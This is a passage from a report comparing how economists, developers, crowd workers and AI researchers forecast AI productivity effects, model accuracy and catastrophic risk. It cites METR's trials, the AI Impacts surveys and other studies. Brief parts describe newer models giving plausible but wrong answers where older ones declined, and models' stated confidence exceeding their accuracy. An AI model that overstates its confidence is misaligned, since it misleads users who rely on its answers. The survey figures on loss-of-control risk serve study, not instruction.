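The academics wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate than average and doctoral students to be less accurate. An organiser who picks a panel by reputation is relying on the same beliefs.

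### Evidence from other experiments

Key-pressing is an artificial task, and academics might have a bigger advantage where detailed knowledge of institutions or markets matters. The experiment's results seem fairly robust. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the two economists later changed the participants and replaced the key-pressing with a coding exercise, and got similar results. We can't tell from this whether the comparison between pools would also hold elsewhere.

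A larger collection of studies suggests that much of this holds more widely. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for the first 100 projects on a website where researchers post forthcoming studies for others to predict. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study did not help. Confident forecasters were less accurate, whereas the pattern among the students and crowd workers was the opposite, so confidence is not a safe basis for choosing or weighting raters.

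Forecasters on the website also tended to overestimate the effects of treatments, although their average forecast was a good guide to which effects were larger. Experts may be slow to give up such optimism. Ahrenshop et al. asked doctoral students, faculty and policy practitioners to predict the results of a field experiment, and told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023), the forecasters were far too optimistic, and the news made little difference to their forecasts. Self-described experts on the subject were especially resistant to it.

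### A trial of AI coding tools

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collected forecasts from several groups of people about the results of a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025. They completed 246 tasks and received $150 an hour.

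The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. All three pools expected AI to save time, and it did the reverse:

| Source of estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Developers, beforehand | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
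| Developers, afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

The measured effect is imprecise because there were so few developers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been very small. But the forecasts were well outside that range, and the slowdown persisted when Becker and colleagues used screen recordings instead of reported times or analysed the data in other ways.

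The developers came closest, but this is poor evidence that they are better forecasters than economists. All the pools answered one question about one average effect, so whichever pool expected least from AI was bound to come closest. Eighty-eight experts in two fields gave nearly identical average answers and were almost equally wrong, which shows that agreement between pools proves little when their errors may have a common source.

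Like the crowd workers, the developers were better at ranking than at estimating absolute values. Their estimates of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as their expected savings shrank. Asking these developers which tasks to give to AI would have been useful even though their estimate of the overall benefit was wrong.

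### Why the specialists overestimated the effect

The experts' forecasts were wrong even though they had received a detailed description of the trial's design, the software projects and the developers' experience with AI tools, and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The trial did not test why, but there are some plausible explanations.

One earlier study found that programmers worked 56% faster with AI, and another found that they worked 21% faster. The experts' forecasts fall between these figures, so the experts may well have started from similar past cases, as the Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to do. But these cases were not similar enough, because the programmers did short, artificial tasks that suit AI well, such as building a very simple web server. Other studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and AI can raise these numbers without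 saving any time.

The developers in the METR trial had much less to gain. Their projects averaged over a million lines of code, with many unwritten rules that were unavailable to the AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and spent time checking and correcting those they accepted. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. To predict the slowdown, a forecaster had to know both how good the developers were without AI and how good the AI was.

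Expertise in machine learning is mainly knowledge of what models can do. That may be why it didn't help here, since a model can perform well in tests and still save an experienced programmer no time. Specialists can also underestimate AI, as experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did when predicting its progress on benchmarks. In the METR trial, the specialists misjudged how a capability would affect people's work. The difference between what a model can do and how much it helps people also matters in biology, where a laboratory trial has tested whether AI helps novices.

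The developers' estimate of the time AI saved them fell only from 24% to 20% after they had used it in the study. Each developer did a given task either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time. Their optimism may have contributed to the slowdown, because they were free to work without AI but kept using it when it slowed them down.

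### The same question a year later

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, and METR's later work suggests that it no longer holds. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers from the first trial (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

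These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Measuring time also became harder once developers had several AI agents working at once. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

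The second trial matters less for comparing raters than its 18% saving might suggest. That figure is close to what the developers had predicted for the first trial, but they were predicting the effect of the tools they had then, and they were still wrong about those. They may have been right about which tasks AI would shorten more. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

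People still estimate a much larger benefit from AI than any of the trials have measured. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey covered different people from the trials, and value is not the same as speed, so these answers don't directly contradict the trials. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group examined, possibly because they knew how far earlier self-reports had been from the measurements.

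## Lay people's expectations of what a language model can do

Researchers have tested whether people who have seen a few of a language model's answers can predict which other questions it will answer correctly. This is a simpler task than that of the forecasters in the METR trial, who had to predict how AI would change people's work. Researchers can check the predictions at once by giving the model the questions, because they are about its present ability rather than future progress, which the public forecasts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Most of the participants have been crowd workers.

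### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) gave crowd workers on Prolific 15 pairs of questions each. For each pair, the worker estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. They collected 18,972 such responses.

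For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, would not affect their view of whether the model could do arithmetic. The researchers therefore steered the survey towards pairs likely to change people's minds. People were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), according to a statistical model fitted to the responses.

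These revisions followed consistent patterns that did not always match what language models can do. People who saw a correct answer to an economics question became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic. Llama-2 (70B), a 2023 model from Meta, answered the economics question correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about players swapping positions in a football team but failed an almost identical one.

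Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's beliefs would match the real answers of eight models. Their score can give extra weight to wrong answers, to represent a cautious user who relies on a model only when confident enough in it. The table shows the scores for four of the models, and higher scores are better.

| Model | User who needs 50% confidence | User who needs 99% confidence |
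|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models for the relaxed user and the worst for the cautious one. The researchers conclude that more capable models can lead people into false confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly measures how much people would doubt wrong answers. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 both mean that people would give wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right, and the models differ by only a percentage point or two. The beliefs are also estimates from a fitted model, applied to 500 sampled pairs of questions. The better-supported finding is that people would have trusted wrong answers from every model about equally.

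### Why a hard success makes an easy failure look impossible

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute such mistakes to what they call human projection. People assume that whoever answers a set of questions has a general level of ability, and that questions most people find hard are hard for everyone. They therefore treat success on a hard question as strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one as equally strong evidence of low ability. They also expect someone with high ability to rarely fail an easy question.

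A made-up example shows how strong these inferences can be. Suppose a test-taker is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong test-takers get 99% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and weak ones get 60% and 2% right. If an observer sees one hard question answered correctly, the probability that the test-taker is strong rises from 50% to 96%, and the expected chance of failing an easy question falls from 20.5% to 2.5%. If the observer instead sees one easy question answered wrongly, the expected chance of success on a hard question falls from 26% to 3%.

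This reasoning works for people but goes wrong when a language model fails on different questions than people do. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for crowd workers, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got it wrong. Participants who could earn money for accuracy then predicted the performance of either ChatGPT (911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (222).

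In both groups, participants thought a correct answer was less likely when a problem was harder for people. The effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT as for a person, so participants made some allowance for the difference, but they should have ignored human difficulty altogether when judging ChatGPT. They also lowered their estimates more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

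People judge errors by human standards in other ways too. In a field experiment, the same researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot, though most of its answers were very useful. One group saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other saw equally useless but stranger answers, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Parents who saw the stranger errors lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of the other group.

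*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which is about alignment rather than capability, found that participants projected both general human traits and their own views onto AI. Averaging many raters' judgements should therefore reduce errors from their individual views, but not errors from shared assumptions about people.

### Failures on easy questions

Human ideas of difficulty still have some use, however. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) reports how 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families performed on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. Participants recruited through Prolific, mostly non-experts, estimated how likely people were to fail at different questions. The researchers used these estimates to place every question on a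 difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe", for example, scored 18, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97.

The models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard. This seems to conflict with the result for ChatGPT on mathematics problems, but Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of difficulty, with sums of up to 100 digits and anagrams of up to 20 letters. Lay ratings of difficulty may separate very easy questions from very hard ones but help little in choosing between two school mathematics problems.

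There was almost no level of difficulty at which users could count on a correct answer. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model got 60% right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions and little on easy ones, though it got almost all science questions up to medium difficulty right. Newer models also declined fewer questions than older ones, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong.

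A second group of participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. They were good at spotting errors only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is much simpler than finding it. On other easy questions, they did not make up for the models' failures. On hard questions they often accepted wrong answers, even though they could recognise that the questions were hard.

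These figures describe models released between 2020 and 2023, and Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models. How people reason about those errors is less likely to have changed, but later studies have only partly tested this.

### Confidence in individual answers

Users usually need to judge an answer they can see rather than predict one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in such answers with the model's own confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned internally to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities. The 301 participants, again from Prolific, saw each question with the model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that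 the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

The study measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong that readers did not get from the explanations.

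People were also overconfident in the models' answers. Some of this may come from the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so participants who expected it to do as well as it does in everyday use would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model was tested on the same questions.

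Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them to tell right answers from wrong ones. People gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. Developers using this method need a reliable measure of the model's confidence, and asking the model may not provide one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of more recent models, found that their confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average.

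Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it. In the GPT-3.5 experiments their discrimination was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference too small to mean much. This is weak evidence about specialists, because few participants had specialist knowledge and the study relied on their own assessment of it. Vafa and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so their results can't show whether a chemist would be better at spotting a model's errors in chemistry.

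### Does feedback improve predictions?

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people who see many of a model's answers, as daily users do, learn only partly where it fails. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, and continued to do so after seeing evidence that they were not.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave people much more practice. Participants made 60 decisions about whether a person or an AI should attempt a mathematics problem, and after each one they learned whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% of problems right whether they were easy or hard for people, while people got 78% of the easy ones right and 23% of the hard ones. The best strategy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. At the end, 34% of those who worked with an AI that had a name and a human manner chose it for all problems, compared with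 15% of those who saw the same AI presented as a "black box".

Some of this overuse may have been bad luck, because participants saw only the results of the option they chose. Someone who tried each option 15 times on the easy problems would have about a 30% chance of seeing the AI do at least as well as humans. But luck does not readily explain the difference between the two presentations. That difference suggests that a less human presentation helps people learn, though its size is uncertain because the groups had only 59 and 58 people.

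A newer experiment found less evidence of human projection. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults on Prolific ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on complex ones.

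The two results are compatible. Anthis and colleagues showed the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily see where the tool failed and had less need to rely on what they knew about people. The experiment also measured how much people would pay to use a tool, which depends on more than their beliefs about its accuracy.

People bid less after seeing the tool make more errors, but not much less. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and had bid exactly what a try was worth, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Caution about losing money, or doubts about their own ability to describe a diagram, could explain why the bids were low, but neither fully explains why they differed so little. Observed success fell by 40 percentage points between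 the most and least accurate versions of the tool, while the bids fell by the equivalent of only 12 points.

### Which job tasks AI can do

Few people know both a line of work and AI well, so for *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked two groups of raters about 844 tasks, such as analysing a loan applicant's credit data. The first group was 1,500 people in 104 occupations, recruited through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn and surveyed between January and May 2025 about tasks they knew from their own work. The second was 52 specialists who build or study AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

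The workers are lay people when it comes to AI but experts in their own jobs. They rated how much they wanted AI to take over each task, while the specialists rated how far current AI could do so. Workers may want to keep a task that AI does well, so a difference between these ratings is not a disagreement about capability. Workers were positive about automating 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work.

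Both pools also rated how much human involvement each task needed, from none to continuous. In 45% of the occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership between worker and AI. Workers were asked how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively, but Shao and colleagues interpret their answers as how much involvement workers want. The specialists' ratings, by contrast, are meant to show how much involvement current AI requires.

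The specialists did not agree closely with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.54 on AI's capability and 0.51 on the human involvement required, even though the researchers added reviews to keep the ratings consistent. This disagreement makes differences between workers and specialists hard to interpret. The researchers also didn't have AI agents attempt the tasks, so the study can't show which group was right.

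Lay opinions can also change once people hear what specialists think. In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations particularly exposed to the technology, and found that telling workers how experts assessed ChatGPT changed their beliefs. An organiser who wants to know what workers expect of AI should therefore ask before showing them any specialist ratings.

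### What crowd raters are good for

There is little reason to ask a crowd whether a model can answer questions that have known answers, because testing the model is cheaper and more accurate. Crowd raters are useful for finding out what users will expect, which no test of the model can measure. Their answers help with this even when they are wrong about the model.

Lay expectations are mainly useful for identifying where people may rely on a model too much. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer was right 39% of the time. A developer can compare the success rate a crowd expects on each type of task with the rate measured in tests. If people expect 90% and the model achieves 60%, that task needs a warning more urgently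 than one where people expect 30% and the model achieves 20%, even though the model is worse at the second task.

Expectations also matter for misuse, though none of these experiments studied people with harmful aims. Someone who sees a model fail a simple question may conclude that it can't help with anything difficult, and give up on a plan it could have helped with. Too much faith in a model may lead people to attempt plans they would otherwise have dismissed, and then follow instructions that don't work. In a risk model, crowd estimates could inform parameters such as how many people try to use a language model for a given purpose, but tests and specialists would still have to supply the chance that they succeed.

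For such uses, the raters should resemble the people whose behaviour is in question. Prolific workers may be reasonable stand-ins for ordinary chatbot users, but probably not for doctors who use a medical model or for experienced criminals. Expectations will also change as people get used to new models, so estimates from 2024 may already be out of date. For this reason, Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting new estimates repeatedly.

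## Surveys of AI researchers: large samples and the effect of wording

Crowd workers can show what ordinary users expect of a language model, but journalists and officials who want to know where AI is heading more often cite the expectations of AI researchers. Their usual source is AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. It is one of the largest surveys of domain experts on any AI question, but most of its questions concern distant events, so nobody can yet score those answers.

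### How the survey works

AI Impacts invites every author it can find from a fixed list of venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. The list began with two machine-learning conferences and since 2023 has covered five conferences and a journal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, reports that 352 of 1,634 authors replied (21%). Response rates have fallen as the invitation list has grown, and in 2023 about 15% of some 20,000 authors took part.

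AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth wave in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

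Grace's *FAQ* on AI Impacts' methods explains how the organisation tries to avoid attracting only people who already worry about AI. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so some questions have few answers mainly because few people saw them. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

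AI Impacts also assigns different versions of a question at random, which makes its survey a good test of how wording affects answers. It asks about dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the years by which they think an event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will have happened by certain dates.

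### Every task or every occupation

The survey's two main questions about human-level AI sound almost the same. One is about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows when the combined forecast for each reaches 50%. The figures for occupations in 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the rest come from Portfolio and the 2017 paper.

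| Wave | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both questions are about feasibility. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and presentation may contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people imagine a very capable machine, while "every occupation" makes them look for the job that would be automated last.

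The format of the question matters too. In the 2016 wave, researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 40. Those asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If format made no difference, that median would have been close to 50%.

The choice of respondents can affect a forecast less than the wording of the question. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), specialists in AI and robotics answered the same question as non-experts, about when a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The specialists' median date for a 50% chance was in the early 2060s, and the non-experts' was roughly two decades earlier. At about the same time, AI Impacts' respondents gave dates 77 years apart depending on whether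 the question was about tasks or occupations, a gap more than three times as large.

Drawing a new sample of similar researchers seems to matter even less. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019, found that newly contacted researchers held views much like those of the 2016 sample, with an overall forecast of a 50% chance by 2060. The agreement is less exact than it looks, because the 2019 definition required "every or almost every task", and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that many other questions had changed.

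People at more specialised conferences give different forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected faster progress than the others and were more certain of it. Across the whole sample, the median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. The later date for 99% makes sense, since the last tasks may well be the hardest. But the date reported for "human-level AI" could be either 2043 or 2068, depending on which threshold is used.

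### Testing the milestone forecasts

AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. In 2016, researchers gave 20 of 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Language models were writing competent school essays by 2023, about three years early, while the date for trucks has not yet arrived. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work.

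One milestone in the surveys is a machine solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. VentureBeat reports that the 2023 respondents expected this to take 27 years, or until about 2050. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the 2024 respondents expected it in about 2054. The expected date for this milestone became later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence became five years earlier. By the end of 2024, the researchers expected machines to beat people at every task 12 years before a machine solved such a problem. It is odd to hold both beliefs, though they do not strictly contradict each other, because mathematicians have solved only one of the seven problems themselves.

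In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. On 24 October, when the claim still lacked independent verification, Todd wrote that formal validation could take several years. The milestone may not depend on this proof, though. OpenAI has also claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems, and the words "such as" in the milestone's wording leave unclear how important a problem must be to count.

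If mathematicians accept the proof, the researchers' forecast will look poor, but a median date of 2054 did not rule out an earlier solution. Assuming a constant yearly chance of success and a 50% chance of a solution by 2054, the chance of a solution by September 2026 would have been about 4%. A 4% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. One such surprise can't show that a pool of raters is biased, but a pool that is often surprised in the same direction probably is.

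Some other specialists expected faster progress. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That implies a 50% chance at least 14 years earlier than in the AI Impacts survey. We can't attribute the difference to expertise, because the panel's question was easier (help counted as well as a full solution) and its members were chosen individually and answered later. Sarma and colleagues also report wide disagreement among the experts, a quarter of whom put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

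Changes in the main forecast also suggest that researchers underestimated the pace of progress. Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 17 years closer. People who make full use of the evidence should revise their forecasts sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other, so two large revisions in the same direction are modest evidence that the earlier forecasts took too little account of progress. They are weaker evidence on whether 2042 is too late or too early, since researchers may have overreacted to recent models. By contrast, the leaders of AI companies have mostly been a little too optimistic, according to Todd.

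### The chance of catastrophe

The most quoted result is the estimated chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024, and the median rose from 5% to 10%. The median probably rose more than the mean because people like round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move it straight from 5% to 10%. Of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question in 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, just enough to make that the median, and 26% gave at least 25%.

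Each respondent sees one of three versions of the question. The first covers extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, the second only cases in which people are unable to control AI, and the third only the next 100 years. In 2023 the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. The outcomes in the second version are a subset of those in the first, so they can't be more likely, yet they received a higher median. AI Impacts emphasises that every version had a median of at least 5%. This is a fair summary of the answers, but it doesn't show that respondents had a firm probability in mind. In another group, a different response format, "1 in X", once produced estimates almost a million times lower.

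These figures also include outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment or other very bad outcomes, and some respondents said so in comments. A headline that gives "an 18% chance of extinction" therefore misreports the question.

Asking about concern instead of probability gives a different impression of the same researchers. In the 2024 wave, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. A researcher can, without contradiction, give catastrophe a 10% chance and worry more about something that is already happening.

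For estimates of catastrophe, unlike estimates of dates, the choice of pool seems to matter more than these small changes of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' general version. Before the event their median was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years after the researchers, and chose from preset ranges. The question was also slightly altered, but no rewording within the AI Impacts survey moved the median by more than five percentage points, so most of the difference probably comes from who answered and when.

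### Who replies

The response rate was 10%, so the people who did not reply could change the result. A reader of Grace's forum post on the third wave, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who don't worry about AI were probably less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently.

Suppose that in 2024 researchers who would give catastrophe at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the rest. They made up 51% of respondents, so they would be about 34% of everyone invited, which is still a large minority, but the median would fall below 10%. In the most extreme case, where nobody who failed to reply would have given 10% or more, the share would be about 4%. The survey alone can't rule that out, but it would require an implausibly strong link between opinion and response.

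AI Impacts has some evidence against a strong link between researchers' views and whether they replied. In 2023, only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and about 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Known differences in response rates between groups don't all push the risk estimates upwards. Women were less likely to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and their estimates of risk were higher.

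Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is AI Impacts' best evidence that committed worriers did not produce the headline figure, but it also weakens the case for treating that figure as expert knowledge. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may reflect a shared sense of what number suits a small but serious risk more than anything they know about AI.

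### Who counts as an AI expert

Publishing at a leading conference shows that someone can do machine-learning research, but not that they can forecast or have studied how AI might cause a catastrophe. Portfolio also notes that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents people who build the most advanced models, because their companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names.

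Safety specialists know the arguments about catastrophe better, but many chose their careers because they already found those arguments convincing. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This is two and a half times the median in the 2024 survey, even though the question covered a shorter period. The organisers invited people partly for their place in that community, so the attendees' agreement does not independently confirm the risk. Selection also affects mainstream researchers, since someone who believes that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous may decide not to help build it. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

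People inside and outside the leading companies also disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 prominent researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and they agreed that AI systems might repeatedly improve themselves. But university researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know about progress that others can't see. They may also have joined because they expected rapid progress, or have been influenced by colleagues who do. Interviews with 25 people aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

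Financial interest may also bias raters, though it is hard to say in which direction. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk and argues that catastrophic scenarios appeal to AI companies because they help with recruitment. Warnings can also make a company's products seem more powerful. But an employee with shares in the company could lose money if warnings led to strict regulation. Academics and safety organisations may find it easier to raise funds when people are worried. Asking raters to declare their interests would at least let readers compare the answers of those with and without a stake.

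In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about half and another at no less than 10%. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade found the participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are useful for understanding why some insiders are worried, but they can't be used to estimate how common their views are.

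Some of the disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate the risk. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and other experts in the Nordic countries about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university gave 60–80%, while others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group thought too little is known to make any estimate. A median leaves out people who refuse to answer, so a survey in which many refuse can make expert opinion seem more settled than it is.

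Experts also disagree about whether artificial general intelligence already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of the sample said that it was already here, and 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The exact percentages are unreliable because the sample is small and the article doesn't give a response rate. But the researchers disagreed about the same AI systems after being given the same definition, so part of the spread in their forecasts must come from different ideas of what would count as reaching a milestone.

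## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters, specialists and the public

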